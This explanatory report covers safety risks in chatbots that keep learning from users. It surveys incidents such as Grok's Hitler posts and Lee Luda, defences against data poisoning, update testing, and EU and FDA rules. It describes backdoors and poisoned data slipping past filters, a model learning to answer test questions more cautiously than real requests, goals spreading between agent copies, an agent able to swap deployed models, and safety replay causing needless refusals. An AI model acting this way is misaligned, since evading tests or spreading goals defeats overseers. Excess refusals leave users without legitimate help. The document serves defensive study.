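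Warnings offer little protection. Meta required BlenderBot's users to acknowledge that it might say offensive things and to agree not to provoke it. That agreement might help Meta answer a user's complaint, but it doesn't cover the people the chatbot insulted, who never agreed to it.

Learning from users makes a company's model even harder to defend. When a model has fixed weights, the company can often point out that the user who received a slur had prompted the model to produce it. If the model learned the slur from one user and repeated it to another, the second user did nothing to provoke it.

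Screenshots of offensive answers also remain after a developer fixes the fault. Fortune (2022) describes images of BlenderBot's answers circulating on Twitter, where Meta could not correct them. Once a chatbot is repaired, people have nothing comparable to share. After xAI fixed Grok, users called for the return of "MechaHitler", and Grok repeated the name in its replies to them.

When a model updates its weights frequently, the checkpoint that produced an answer may be out of service within hours. Unless the company saved that checkpoint and the conversation, it can't reproduce the answer or show that a screenshot is fake.

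### Why a company may not know the cause

xAI could name a cause within days because instructions are text. Its engineers ran experiments in which they removed parts of the instructions, and so identified the lines responsible. They had no need to retrain the model.

Finding the cause of learned behaviour takes longer. If a company has saved 100 checkpoints, it can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the change and repeat, which finds the responsible update in about seven tests. This works only if the behaviour appeared at one point and then persisted. To find which data in that update caused the behaviour, engineers would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and compare the results.

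Emergent misalignment makes the cause harder to find because the training data responsible may not resemble the output. An engineer trying to find out why a model praised Hitler would search the training data for Nazi material and would have no reason to suspect bad advice about cars.

Grok's own explanation of its posts isn't reliable evidence of what caused them. According to PolitiFact, Grok attributed them to "an earlier model iteration", while xAI said the underlying model was not the cause.

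It is even harder to promise that the behaviour has gone. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in a million is offensive, a company would need to ask the model about 3 million questions like those that hostile users ask and get no offensive answers (0.999999^3,000,000 ≈ 5%). At a rate of one in a million, a service that gives 10 million answers a day would still produce about ten offensive ones.

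Retraining can remove most of the visible problem. Wang and colleagues retrained a model that had become misaligned through insecure code. Training it on secure code for 35 gradient steps cut its misalignment to 0.1%, and training it on correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. But some of the other bad behaviours they measured had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. Domingues and colleagues also cite research in which models given common fixes passed standard tests but still misbehaved in particular contexts. A company can truthfully say that it has restored an earlier checkpoint or that its tests no longer find the behaviour, but users may still see it again.

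### What the incidents cost

Legal penalties are the easiest consequence to measure. In April 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of data protection law. The fine came to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 people whose messages the company had used.

Private claims could cost Scatter Lab far more than the regulator's fine. In June 2025, a Seoul court ordered the company to pay plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each because it had not obtained meaningful consent, according to Hogan Lovells' *South Korea*. Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*, reports that the lowest award was 100,000 won and that the company appealed. At the highest award, payments to 259 plaintiffs would exceed the fine.

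Both penalties were for the use of private messages, not for the offensive replies. But the replies attracted the news coverage that led the regulator to investigate. Offensive output can therefore lead to penalties even where it breaks no law, because it draws attention to how a company obtained its training data.

A company may also have to withdraw its product, though responses have varied widely. Microsoft abandoned Tay, xAI briefly paused Grok's replies, and OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o with an earlier one. Meta kept BlenderBot online and defended it. Turkey also banned Grok in the week of the Hitler posts, but for insulting the country's president.

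The effect on sales, staff and share prices is much harder to isolate. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, announced her departure in the same week as Grok's posts, but her announcement didn't mention them and the departure had reportedly been planned for months. Share prices are little help in these cases because Tay was a free experiment inside a very large company and xAI's shares were not publicly traded. These incidents therefore provide too little evidence to put a figure on the damage to a company's reputation.

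### Harm to the people targeted

How much an answer embarrasses a company is a poor guide to how much harm the answer does. BlenderBot's claim to be a plumber embarrassed Meta but hurt nobody, while one of Grok's posts accused a named woman of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. Taking Grok offline prevented more such posts but did not remove copies of that one already in circulation.

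The chatbot Lee Luda insulted minorities in its replies, and its developer, Scatter Lab, exposed people who had never used it. The company also published 1,431 of the private messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, revealing 22 people's first names and 34 locations. The court awarded damages to people whose data the company had used, but its judgment gave nothing to the people the chatbot had insulted.

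Some harm never becomes public. If a model gives slightly worse career advice to one ethnic group, no single answer looks offensive enough to share, and the people affected can't see what others were told. A company that judges its model by the complaints it receives could train away the slurs and leave the discrimination in place. The risk is greater when a private adapter serves one employer's recruitment staff. If the staff share the model's bias, they will accept its recommendations, and each acceptance will become training data for the next update.

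## Defences at each stage of an update

Developers can defend an update at every stage, from user input to deployment of the new checkpoint. Most published tests cover one defence on a small model during a single update, so they provide little evidence of how well several defences would work together over hundreds of updates.

### Learning whom to trust

Developers of a product that learns from strangers have to decide whose data to use. In 2022, the year Meta released BlenderBot 3, its researchers Ju, Xu and colleagues studied this problem in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They trained a small classifier to separate safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users. Half of the users labelled every message correctly, and the other half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

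The most effective defence judged users as well as individual messages:

1. Split the data into several parts, and train a model on all but one of them.
2. Use that model to predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeat until every message has a prediction.
3. If a user's labels disagree with the predictions too often, discard everything from that user.
4. For everyone else, discard only the messages where the label and the prediction disagree.

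| Training data | Classifier's error rate |
|---|---|
| Honest users only | 4% |
| Half trolls, no defence | 31% |
| Half trolls, suspicious users discarded | 23% |
| Half trolls, suspicious messages discarded | 19% |
| Half trolls, both discarded | 12% |
| Half trolls, bad data removed with perfect knowledge | 8% |

Only 54% of the messages the combined method discarded should have been discarded, so it wasted a lot of good data. It also did worse than no defence against trolls who sent only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all safe, with an error rate of 28% rather than 21%. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the model had nothing to check the trolls' labels against. Real conversations pose a similar problem, because most arrive without any labels.

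Judging the user did help on 527 real messages from BlenderBot's users. The researchers scored each message by

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

where f is how trustworthy the message looks, g is the average for the same person's other messages, and α sets the balance between them. With α at 0.5, a message that scores 0.6 by itself ends up at 0.75 if the person's other messages average 0.9, and at 0.4 if they average 0.2.

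Newer methods estimate each rater's reliability statistically. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) alternates between inferring the better answer in each comparison, giving more weight to reliable raters' votes, and re-estimating each rater's reliability from how well their votes match the inferred answers. Suppose two raters who are right 60% of the time prefer answer A, and one who is right 90% of the time prefers B. The odds in favour of A are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.1/0.9) = 0.25, so B is probably better despite losing the vote.

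Adding this method to DPO raised a Llama model's win rate on a set of hard questions from 43.7% to 46.6% but lowered a Qwen model's from 78.2% to 77.1%. The method needs several people to rate the same answer, whereas an answer in a private chat normally has one reader. Its estimates were also unstable for people who had rated few answers, and most chatbot users rate few. The experiments tested ordinary disagreement between raters, not an organised attack. A coordinated group that outnumbered honest raters on an obscure subject could appear to be the reliable ones because its members would agree with each other.

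Attackers can also earn trust before abusing it. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a system that protects an agent's stored notes, gives each source of notes a score of

trust = a / (a + b)

where a grows with good behaviour and b with bad. They start at 2 and 1, so trust starts at 0.67. One simulated source behaved well for 100 operations and then began adding contradictory material, and its trust fell from 0.90 to 0.25. If the score had counted every action equally, 100 good actions would have raised trust to 0.99, and it would have taken 101 bad ones to bring it down to 0.5. A system that punishes bad behaviour more heavily reacts faster, but it may also shut out honest users who make a few mistakes. When the model trains on the data, lowering a source's trust also comes too late to remove what the model has already learned from it.

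### Replacing bad examples

Content filters always miss some harmful examples, and those can be enough to change a model. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on conversations, 30% of which contained offensive replies. They then sent it 1,000 toxic messages and counted its toxic replies.

| Training | Toxic replies |
|---|---|
| Clean data | 8.8% |
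| Poisoned data, no defence | 50.8% |
| Flagged examples removed | 28.2% |
| Flagged replies replaced with harmless ones | 7.1% |
| Replies replaced, then preference tuning | 1.2% |

The preference tuning pairs each flagged reply with its harmless replacement and trains the model to prefer the replacement. The effect extends to similar replies that the filter missed. In one test, training with both steps took 2.49 hours of computing, compared with 1.22 hours for ordinary training, not counting the time needed to generate the replacements.

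The defence also worked on a much smaller chatbot that retrained periodically on its conversations, including those with attackers posing as ordinary users. It cut the share of toxic messages that got toxic replies from 55% to 0.6%, while an earlier filter cut it to 18%.

The method still depends on the filter detecting some of the harm, so poisoned data that looks entirely harmless would get past it. When the researchers weakened the filter so that it caught only 15% of the most common kind of toxicity in another dataset, 46% of replies were toxic, compared with about 60% with no defence. The true rates are probably higher, because the automatic judge that counted toxic replies missed about 40% of them when it was tested.

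*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a blog post about AI agents that keep learning, points out that an attacker could show such an agent malicious examples one at a time, making the pattern harder to detect. A company that sells fine-tuning, by contrast, can inspect a customer's whole dataset before training on it. The developer of a continually learning agent could similarly collect several days of data and inspect it together, but this would slow updates.

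### Limiting each account's influence

Some bad data will get past any filter, so developers can also limit how much each account contributes. With a cap of ten ratings per account, an attacker would need 100 accounts to submit 1,000 ratings. Verifying 100 American accounts at $0.26 each would cost only $26, so a cap works better if new accounts also have to wait before their ratings count.

A robust average limits the size of each contribution as well. An ordinary update averages the gradients from many examples, so an attacker can move the average any distance with one extreme contribution. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two alternatives for training split across many computers, some of them controlled by attackers. For each weight, the median takes the middle value, while the trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest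 values and averages the rest.

Suppose nine honest accounts send changes to a weight of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, and each attacking account sends −50. The size limit here cuts every value to between −2 and 2, and the trimmed mean drops one value from each end.

| Rule | No attacker | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1.00 | −4.10 | −8.27 |
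| Average with a size limit | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.00 | 0.98 | −4.69 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The trimmed mean fails against two attackers because it drops only one low value. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) gives a limit on its error that holds if the developer has estimated the number of attackers correctly. If p is the attackers' share and ζ measures how much the honest contributions differ from each other, the error is at most

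ζ × √(2p(1 − p)) / (1 − 2p)

This is about 0.5ζ when attackers make up 10% of participants and 3.5ζ when they make up 40%. Chatbot users want very different things, so ζ would be large, and an attacker could do damage while staying within the range of honest contributions.

According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the worst-case error of both the median and the trimmed mean can exceed that of the best possible method by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of weights. For an adapter grid with 65,536 weights, that factor is 256.

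Robust averages also discard information that comes from only a few accounts. If 18 of 20 accounts never use a programming library, they might contribute 0 to the update of a weight that matters only for that library, while the other two contribute 1. The median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values. The model then learns nothing about the library, whether those two accounts belong to attackers or experts. The software also has to calculate a separate gradient for each account, which takes more memory and time than averaging everything together.

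Some raters exaggerate to get their own way, without meaning to harm the product. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one such rater can ruin the result of an existing training method by claiming a strong preference about something that no rater, including the one exaggerating, cares about. Any method that removes every incentive to lie must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options, so with k raters it may, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average benefit. A median-based method comes close to removing the incentive under extra assumptions, but it needs many comparisons from each rater. Quadrupling the number of comparisons only halves the limit on what a rater can gain by lying.

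Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, gave less weight to comparisons where the estimated reward is uncertain. They proved a limit on the total reward lost when an attacker flips at most C ratings. The part of the limit due to the attack grows in proportion to C, however many honest ratings there are. Adding honest ratings therefore reduces the average damage if C stays fixed, but not if the attacker always supplies 1% of the ratings. The proof assumes that the reward is a simple weighted sum of known features, which is far from how a language model scores text.

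### Separate adapters

Giving each customer a separate adapter limits the damage from an attack that gets past the other defences. An attacker who poisons one adapter affects only the people it serves, and the company can delete that adapter without touching the others. Separate adapters also keep one customer's secrets out of another customer's answers. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises the more speculative risk that if copies of an agent share weight updates, goals that one copy acquires could spread to the rest. Separate adapters would reduce this risk too.

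The drawback of giving each customer a separate adapter is that it can't learn from other customers' problems. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 sessions. A service that pools a million sessions a day will encounter it about 100 times a day, while a firm with 200 sessions a day will encounter it about once every 50 days. The firm's adapter may never get enough examples to learn a fix that a shared model could have learned in an afternoon.

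Separate adapters also leave each customer with fewer honest examples to dilute an attack. A company could look for improvements that appear in many adapters and add them to the main model in an ordinary, reviewed release. It would need a robust average to combine them safely.

### Replaying safety data

Even harmless training can weaken a model's refusals, and adapters don't reliably prevent this. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated the problem as catastrophic forgetting and tested six methods designed to prevent it. The most reliable was dark experience replay, or DER. It stores some harmful requests along with the safe model's raw scores for each possible next token, which show how strongly the model favoured refusing. During the update, training lowers

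loss = L_user + λ × average of (current scores − stored scores)²

where L_user is the ordinary loss on the new data and λ sets the importance of the old behaviour. The model can learn the new task, but the loss rises if its responses to the stored requests change.

The researchers gave a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights safety training, then trained an adapter for it on mathematics, film reviews or code. They used 5% as many stored safety examples as new examples. The table shows attack success rates afterwards.

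| New task | Harmless data, ordinary training | Harmless data, replay | 10% harmful data, ordinary training | 10% harmful data, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.0% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 2.3% |
| Film reviews | 6.2% | 0.7% | 78.3% | 5.9% |
| Code | 46.4% | 0.5% | 86.9% | 1.7% |

With replay, the attack success rate was only 4.8% even when 30% of the mathematics data was harmful. Another method stores no safety data and instead keeps the model's internal activity on the new data close to its original activity. Its attack success rate rose from 2.7% with 10% harmful data to 55.6% with 20%. Cutting replay's stored examples from 250 to 50 raised its rate on mathematics only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Replay also protected a Mistral model and a small Gemma model.

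The main drawback of replay was excessive caution. After training on the mathematics data with 10% harmful examples, the model with replay refused 14.4% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary training. Accuracy on mathematics problems also fell slightly, from 22.4% to 20.8%. In a live product, users would complain about the unnecessary refusals, and training on those complaints would counteract the replay.

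These tests covered one update, and the harmful examples were openly harmful. Replay protects the behaviour shown in its stored examples, so there is little reason to expect it to protect against a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of them.

### Updates with a mathematical guarantee

Replay makes unsafe changes less likely but can't rule them out. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to calculate in advance how far the weights can move while still meeting a chosen requirement, such as 90% accuracy on an earlier task. The result is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for every weight. To check a box, the method runs test inputs through the network using these limits instead of exact weights, which gives a bound on the worst result for any weights in the box. It enlarges the box while trying to keep that bound acceptable,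 then checks the final box.

During later training, software moves any weight that leaves the box back to the nearest limit. The guarantee depends only on the weights' final values, so it holds for any training data, including poisoned data. It also holds for any number of updates within the same box, so small changes can't add up to a violation.

Suppose a model's output is w₁ + w₂, both weights start at 0.5, and the output must be at least 0.8. Keeping each weight between 0.4 and 0.6 is safe, because the output can't fall below 0.8. If an update proposes weights of 0.3 and 0.8, the software changes them to 0.4 and 0.6. But the proposed weights were also safe, with an output of 1.1. Separate limits on each weight can't allow one to fall further when the other rises, so the method sometimes blocks useful learning.

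In deep networks, this excess caution builds up from layer to layer, and the limits on the early layers can become so tight that those layers barely change. The guarantee also needs a margin for error, because it rests on a sample of test inputs. For a measure between 0 and 1, N test inputs and a chance β of being wrong, the margin is

√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

With 1,000 inputs and a 5% chance of being wrong, this is about 0.039. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, the worst error rate in the box can be at most 6.1% on the test inputs.

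The largest network the researchers updated in full was a small digit recogniser with two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and one further layer. For photographs, they updated only the last layer of an 18-layer network after its first task. For hate speech and sentiment, they trained a single layer on top of text representations from existing language models, whose weights stayed fixed. The method often performed about as well on the new tasks as standard alternatives, but none of these experiments certified chatbot text. A model could also meet a guarantee of average accuracy and still contain a backdoor if the trigger was rare or absent in the test inputs.

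### Tracking changes in character

Developers can also look inside a model for signs that training is changing its character. Anthropic published a method for this, persona vectors, in August 2025. Researchers instruct a model to show a trait, such as flattery, and then to avoid it, and record its internal activity in both cases. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v, associated with the trait. If a is the model's average activity on a fixed set of questions, then

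shift = (a_after − a_before) · v / |v|

measures how far an update has moved the model towards that trait. Anthropic tested this on two open models with 7 billion and 8 billion weights, for malice, flattery and making up facts. The shifts during fine-tuning closely tracked how strongly the models showed each trait afterwards.

The same vectors can flag training data likely to cause a shift and can help prevent one. If developers add the vector for a trait to the model's activations during training, training shifts the weights less toward that trait. The developers then remove the vector before release.

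This works only for traits that someone has thought to measure. The shift is also an average over many questions, so it could miss a backdoor or a change confined to one subject, much as the perplexity detector missed the session attacks.

Another proposal, from *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, is to give a model that keeps learning a small amount of character training, which teaches it how to behave, before each daily redeployment. This might correct changes that nobody had measured, but the post presents no experiment testing how well it would work. The training might also fail to improve behaviour in situations unlike its examples.

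### Testing, releasing and reversing an update

A release gate needs test questions that stay hidden from users and never enter the training data, because an attacker who knew them could design poisoned data that the tests would miss. Developers also need to compare each checkpoint with both its predecessor and an older, thoroughly tested one, since small declines add up over successive updates.

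Testing an update thoroughly takes time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer needs to ask the old and new checkpoints about 2,300 questions each. A service that updates every five hours would have to repeat this almost five times a day and would still miss smaller changes.

Gradual rollout limits the damage from faults that the tests miss. The company first gives the new checkpoint to perhaps 1% of users. If the service has a million conversations a day and a fault affects one in 10,000, this group will have about 2,080 conversations in five hours, with a 19% chance of encountering the fault. Waiting two days raises the chance to 86% but gives up most of the speed of frequent updating. Somebody also has to recognise the fault, which may be harder when users like it, as they may with a model that flatters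 them.

*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a textbook chapter on AI systems that use personal data, recommends version control and records of automated tests so that engineers can trace what changed when an update goes wrong and return to an earlier version. If going back isn't the best response, the chapter suggests filtering the model's inputs and outputs or taking the model offline.

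Signing the record of each update makes it harder to falsify. Software computes short digital fingerprints of the data, the training code and the checkpoint, adds the fingerprint of the previous record and signs the result with a secret key. If an intruder swaps the checkpoint kept for rollback, its fingerprint will no longer match the one in the record. An intruder who also steals the key can sign false records, and a valid signature doesn't show that the data was harmless. Keeping the data for later investigation may conflict with privacy law.

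Rollback requires storage as well as records. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, so updating it every five hours would produce nearly 10 terabytes of checkpoints a day. A company can keep all the recent checkpoints and fewer of the older ones, but it needs at least one from before the model began learning from users. According to the textbook chapter, many organisations retrain from scratch every month or year, with smaller updates in between. Retraining from scratch can remove accumulated faults, provided the bad data doesn't go back in.

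Companies can also separate permission to train from permission to deploy. The coding agent in Irregular's experiment could replace the model behind other services because it had both. If the training system can only submit candidates, and a separate system with its own credentials releases them, an intruder who controls training still can't put a model into service directly. But if the second system automatically releases any candidate that passes the tests, it will also release a model trained on poisoned data if that model passes. Requiring a person's approval adds some protection but delays releases.

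### Keeping the weights fixed

A company can avoid most of these problems by leaving the weights fixed and storing what the agent learns as readable notes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* favours this approach because a filter can inspect what the agent kept as well as what it was shown. Deleting the notes returns the agent to the version the company tested.

Shao and colleagues found that notes can still make an agent less safe. Attackers can also plant malicious notes. In its simulated attacks, *SuperLocalMemory* separated malicious sources from honest ones without flagging any honest source, but a careful attacker might behave more like an honest source than the simulated attackers did.

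People can check notes only if there are few enough to read. One developer who used that system for three months accumulated 182 memories, which a person could read in an afternoon. A service with a million such users would have 182 million, so software would have to do nearly all the checking. Notes are also easy to copy, so an agent trying to spread its goals could give its notes to other agents without stealing any weights.

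The larger objection is that a model may not be able to learn everything from notes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that readable notes will plausibly be enough for most office work, but that the hardest research may require changes to the weights. It quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that no model could invent whole new fields of knowledge while storing everything it had learned as text.

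A company could combine the two approaches by using notes for everyday learning and occasionally training reviewed notes into the weights. The post describes a similar compromise, in which a company lets an agent learn freely for internal use and releases copies only as often as it can test them thoroughly. Customers would wait longer for improvements, but staff would have time to examine each release. That extra time helps only if the company acts on what staff find, and OpenAI did not act on its testers' doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o.

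## Testing and regulating a model that keeps changing

Most safety testing assumes that people will use the same model the testers examined. If a company freezes the weights before testing, this assumption holds until the next release, but if the model learns from its users, it holds only until the next weight update.

### Why test results go out of date

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe a learning system by its state, z, which includes its weights, its stored notes and anything else it carries over from earlier use. Its answer y to a question x is a random draw from

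p(y | z, x)

A model with fixed weights and no memory stays the same between uses, so the answers testers get are a fair guide to the answers other people will get. A learning system changes with each update. One update usually changes little, so an old test result is still useful for predicting how the next checkpoint will behave, but it becomes a weaker guide with every further update.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that safety test results become less reliable over time if a model keeps learning. It gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to write malware during testing. Over the next six months, security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses requests, and because most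 of them are honest, it learns to comply when they object. Its test results no longer describe its behaviour, even though nobody has attacked it. It might also learn to recognise the formal style of test questions and answer them more cautiously than ordinary requests, in which case even a new test would be misleading.

Testing is harder still when every user has a private adapter. At the 2,300 questions per model calculated earlier, testing a million adapters would take 2.3 billion answers. If a company instead tested 300 adapters chosen at random and found none unsafe, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were unsafe (0.99^300 ≈ 5%), but that could still mean almost 10,000 unsafe adapters among the million. A random sample is also likely to miss the few adapters whose users have deliberately trained away the safeguards, so the company should separately test the adapters whose behaviour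 has changed most.

### What it would cost to test every update

A company that releases one model a quarter needs four full evaluations a year. If it updated the model every five hours, it would need 1,752 (365 × 24 / 5).

Suppose a full evaluation takes five people two weeks, including experts who check whether the model will help someone build a weapon. Four evaluations would take 40 person-weeks, less than one full-time employee works in a year. Evaluating all 1,752 updates would take 17,520 person-weeks, or about 380 people working 46 weeks a year. Even with that many staff, the model would go through another 67 updates during each two-week evaluation.

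Most of the testing therefore has to be automatic, as some of Cursor's already is. Asking every new checkpoint the same 2,300 questions would take about 4 million answers a year, which is little for a service with a million conversations a day. Experts could then examine one checkpoint a week, which would take about 11 full-time staff. On average, they would report a lasting fault about two and a half weeks after it appeared. If a fault disappeared at the next update, they would have only a 3% chance of examining the checkpoint that had it.

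Frequent testing creates another problem if the model learns from the tests. The Oxford essay warns that the model might learn to pass evaluations rather than to be safe. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose switching off learning during each test, which solves this as long as the test conversations don't enter the training data later.

### Testing the paths a model could take

Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing after every update would be ideal but consider it infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn separately from each user. They propose instead to test trajectories, the paths that a system's behaviour takes as it learns.

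Before release, the developer would run many copies of the system through long periods of simulated use. Testers would script some of the inputs, including attacks, and simulated users would supply others by reacting to the system's answers. In some runs, the system would choose its own next task. The developer would regularly pause the learning and run ordinary safety tests. The results would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop, and how often it develops them in normal use.

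The developer could then use these records to train a monitor that predicts how a system will change. The monitor might use the system's current state and likely inputs to estimate the chance that its refusal rate will fall below a set level within 50 updates. After release, the monitor could warn the developer before that happened.

Forecasts of this kind fail if small differences between systems grow. Suppose two copies differ by 0.001 on some measure of behaviour, and each update multiplies the difference by 1.1. The difference reaches 0.12 after 50 updates and nearly 14 after 100, so long-range predictions would be useless. If each update multiplied it by 0.9 instead, the copies would become more alike and easier to predict.

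A system could also have several stable patterns of behaviour, with its early experience determining which one it settles into. Even if every simulated copy settled into a safe pattern, an unusual series of inputs might lead to an unsafe one, and an attacker would look for such a series. A single simulation can show that an unsafe pattern exists, but testers cannot rule one out by running more simulations.

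Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to choose learning methods that make prediction easier. These include update rules that shrink differences, limits on how much a system can learn before its next check, and automatic pauses or rollbacks when the monitor's forecasts become unreliable. They argue for this approach but report no experiments, so nobody yet knows how well it would work on a commercial product.

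The Oxford essay aims its recommendations more at regulators. It suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that testers examined, retesting the model automatically if it passes that limit, and keeping detailed logs of what it learned. It also suggests keeping the parts of a model that encode safety behaviour separate from the parts that learn, and replacing one-off approval with continuous certification. The essay acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

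Its most ambitious suggestion is to check the mechanisms inside the model. If researchers knew, for example, that 50 particular internal features produced refusals, software could check after every batch of updates that those features were still there. But such a check could have passed the models that Guo and colleagues trained on harmless data, because the refusal signal remained in those models even when they stopped refusing.

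### When partial retesting might be enough

Most updates are small, and repeating every test after each one may be wasteful. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that under existing EU product rules, a manufacturer that substantially modifies a product must have it assessed again but need not repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect. CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, wants routine updates to stay outside the reassessment rules. To catch gradual drift, it suggests that regulators consider periodic checks on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial change.

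Engineers often can't tell which behaviors a change to a language model will affect, whereas they can usually tell which parts of a machine a change will affect. For example, training a model on bad advice about cars can make it recommend robbing a bank. A company that wants to skip some tests after an update therefore needs evidence that those tests would not have found a problem.

A limit on how much updates can change a model should apply to the total change since the last full test, not just to each update, because small changes add up. Suppose no update can change the rate of harmful answers by more than 0.1 percentage points. Over 144 updates, or 30 days, changes of that size in random directions would typically add up to about 0.1 × √144 = 1.2 points. If they all went in the same direction, they would add up to 14.4 points. Users who complain about refusals push the model in one direction.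 The limit should also measure behaviour, because small changes to the weights can remove refusals. The guarantee from Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues meets both conditions, but so far only for much simpler tasks than conversation.

The company could also compare a short test with the full one by running both on 100 updates. If the full test finds no bad updates that the short test missed, the company can be 95% confident that such misses occur in fewer than 3% of updates (0.97^100 ≈ 5%). But at 1,752 updates a year, a 3% rate could still mean about 52 missed bad updates annually. To show with the same confidence that there would be fewer than one a year, the company would need about 5,250 comparisons without a miss, which is three years' worth of updates. A company could realistically gather this evidence for a narrow product with a cheap full test, but not for a general chatbot that needs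 weeks of expert testing.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's specific rules for systems that keep learning apply only to high-risk systems. These are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems for listed purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk unless someone adapts it for one of those purposes.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers of systems that keep learning must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. This can happen when a hiring tool learns from staff accepting its biased recommendations. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

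The wording of the EU AI Act leaves some cases unclear. The rule on feedback loops concerns the system's own biased outputs, so it may not cover prejudice that comes from users, although the general duty of consistent performance might. The security rule concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities. Someone who opens an account and leaves dishonest ratings is allowed to submit ratings, so a company could argue that the rule doesn't apply. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects.

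A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and a substantial modification requires a new one. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the purpose of the rule, adds that the provider must have assessed those changes at that point.

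A system can therefore update every day without a new assessment, as long as it stays within limits described beforehand. It is unclear how precise those limits must be. CERRE describes a hiring tool that its owner regularly retrains on the latest 12 months of applications, which slightly shifts its performance between demographic groups. CERRE leaves open whether this is a substantial modification. The provider has an incentive to describe the limits broadly, but it can't meaningfully assess a plan that lets the model learn whatever users teach it. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds the same uncertainty for medical devices, which must also meet separate EU rules.

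None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It left the special rules for learning systems unchanged. Most systems already on the market by then will have to meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The regulation doesn't specify whether what a model learns counts as a change in its design.

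Companies also lack most of the technical standards that would help them prove compliance. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

Regulators will have considerable powers to investigate after something goes wrong. If one company developed both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office will usually supervise that system. It can order the company to provide access to the system, explain how it works and retain relevant data. But an order to retain data can't recover a checkpoint the company has already deleted. Providers must keep automatic logs of what a high-risk system does, but an investigator could not use these logs to rerun an old version.

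### Medical software in the United States

Medical device manufacturers normally need new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a significant change to a device. Since the end of 2022, US law has let them submit a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes that follow it need no new application.

In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA recommends that a plan for updating AI software contain a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data collection, retraining, performance tests and release. The manufacturer should say whether updates happen automatically, and whether every device gets the same update or some adapt to a particular hospital or patient.

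For example, a plan might let software that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, retrain every night on a hospital's own records. The plan could require each new version to detect at least 90% of cases in a fixed test set without raising more false alarms than the previous version. If a new version failed, the previous one would stay in service.

This approach could work for daily updates because the software has one task and doctors eventually learn whether its warnings were right. Nobody could write such a plan for a chatbot that might learn anything, because the plan would have to list each change and a test for it. The medical software's manufacturer is responsible for following its plan, whoever supplied the data, and FDA inspectors can compare its records with the protocol. This is a stronger check than the AI Act provides for hiring tools, whose providers assess their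 own conformity.

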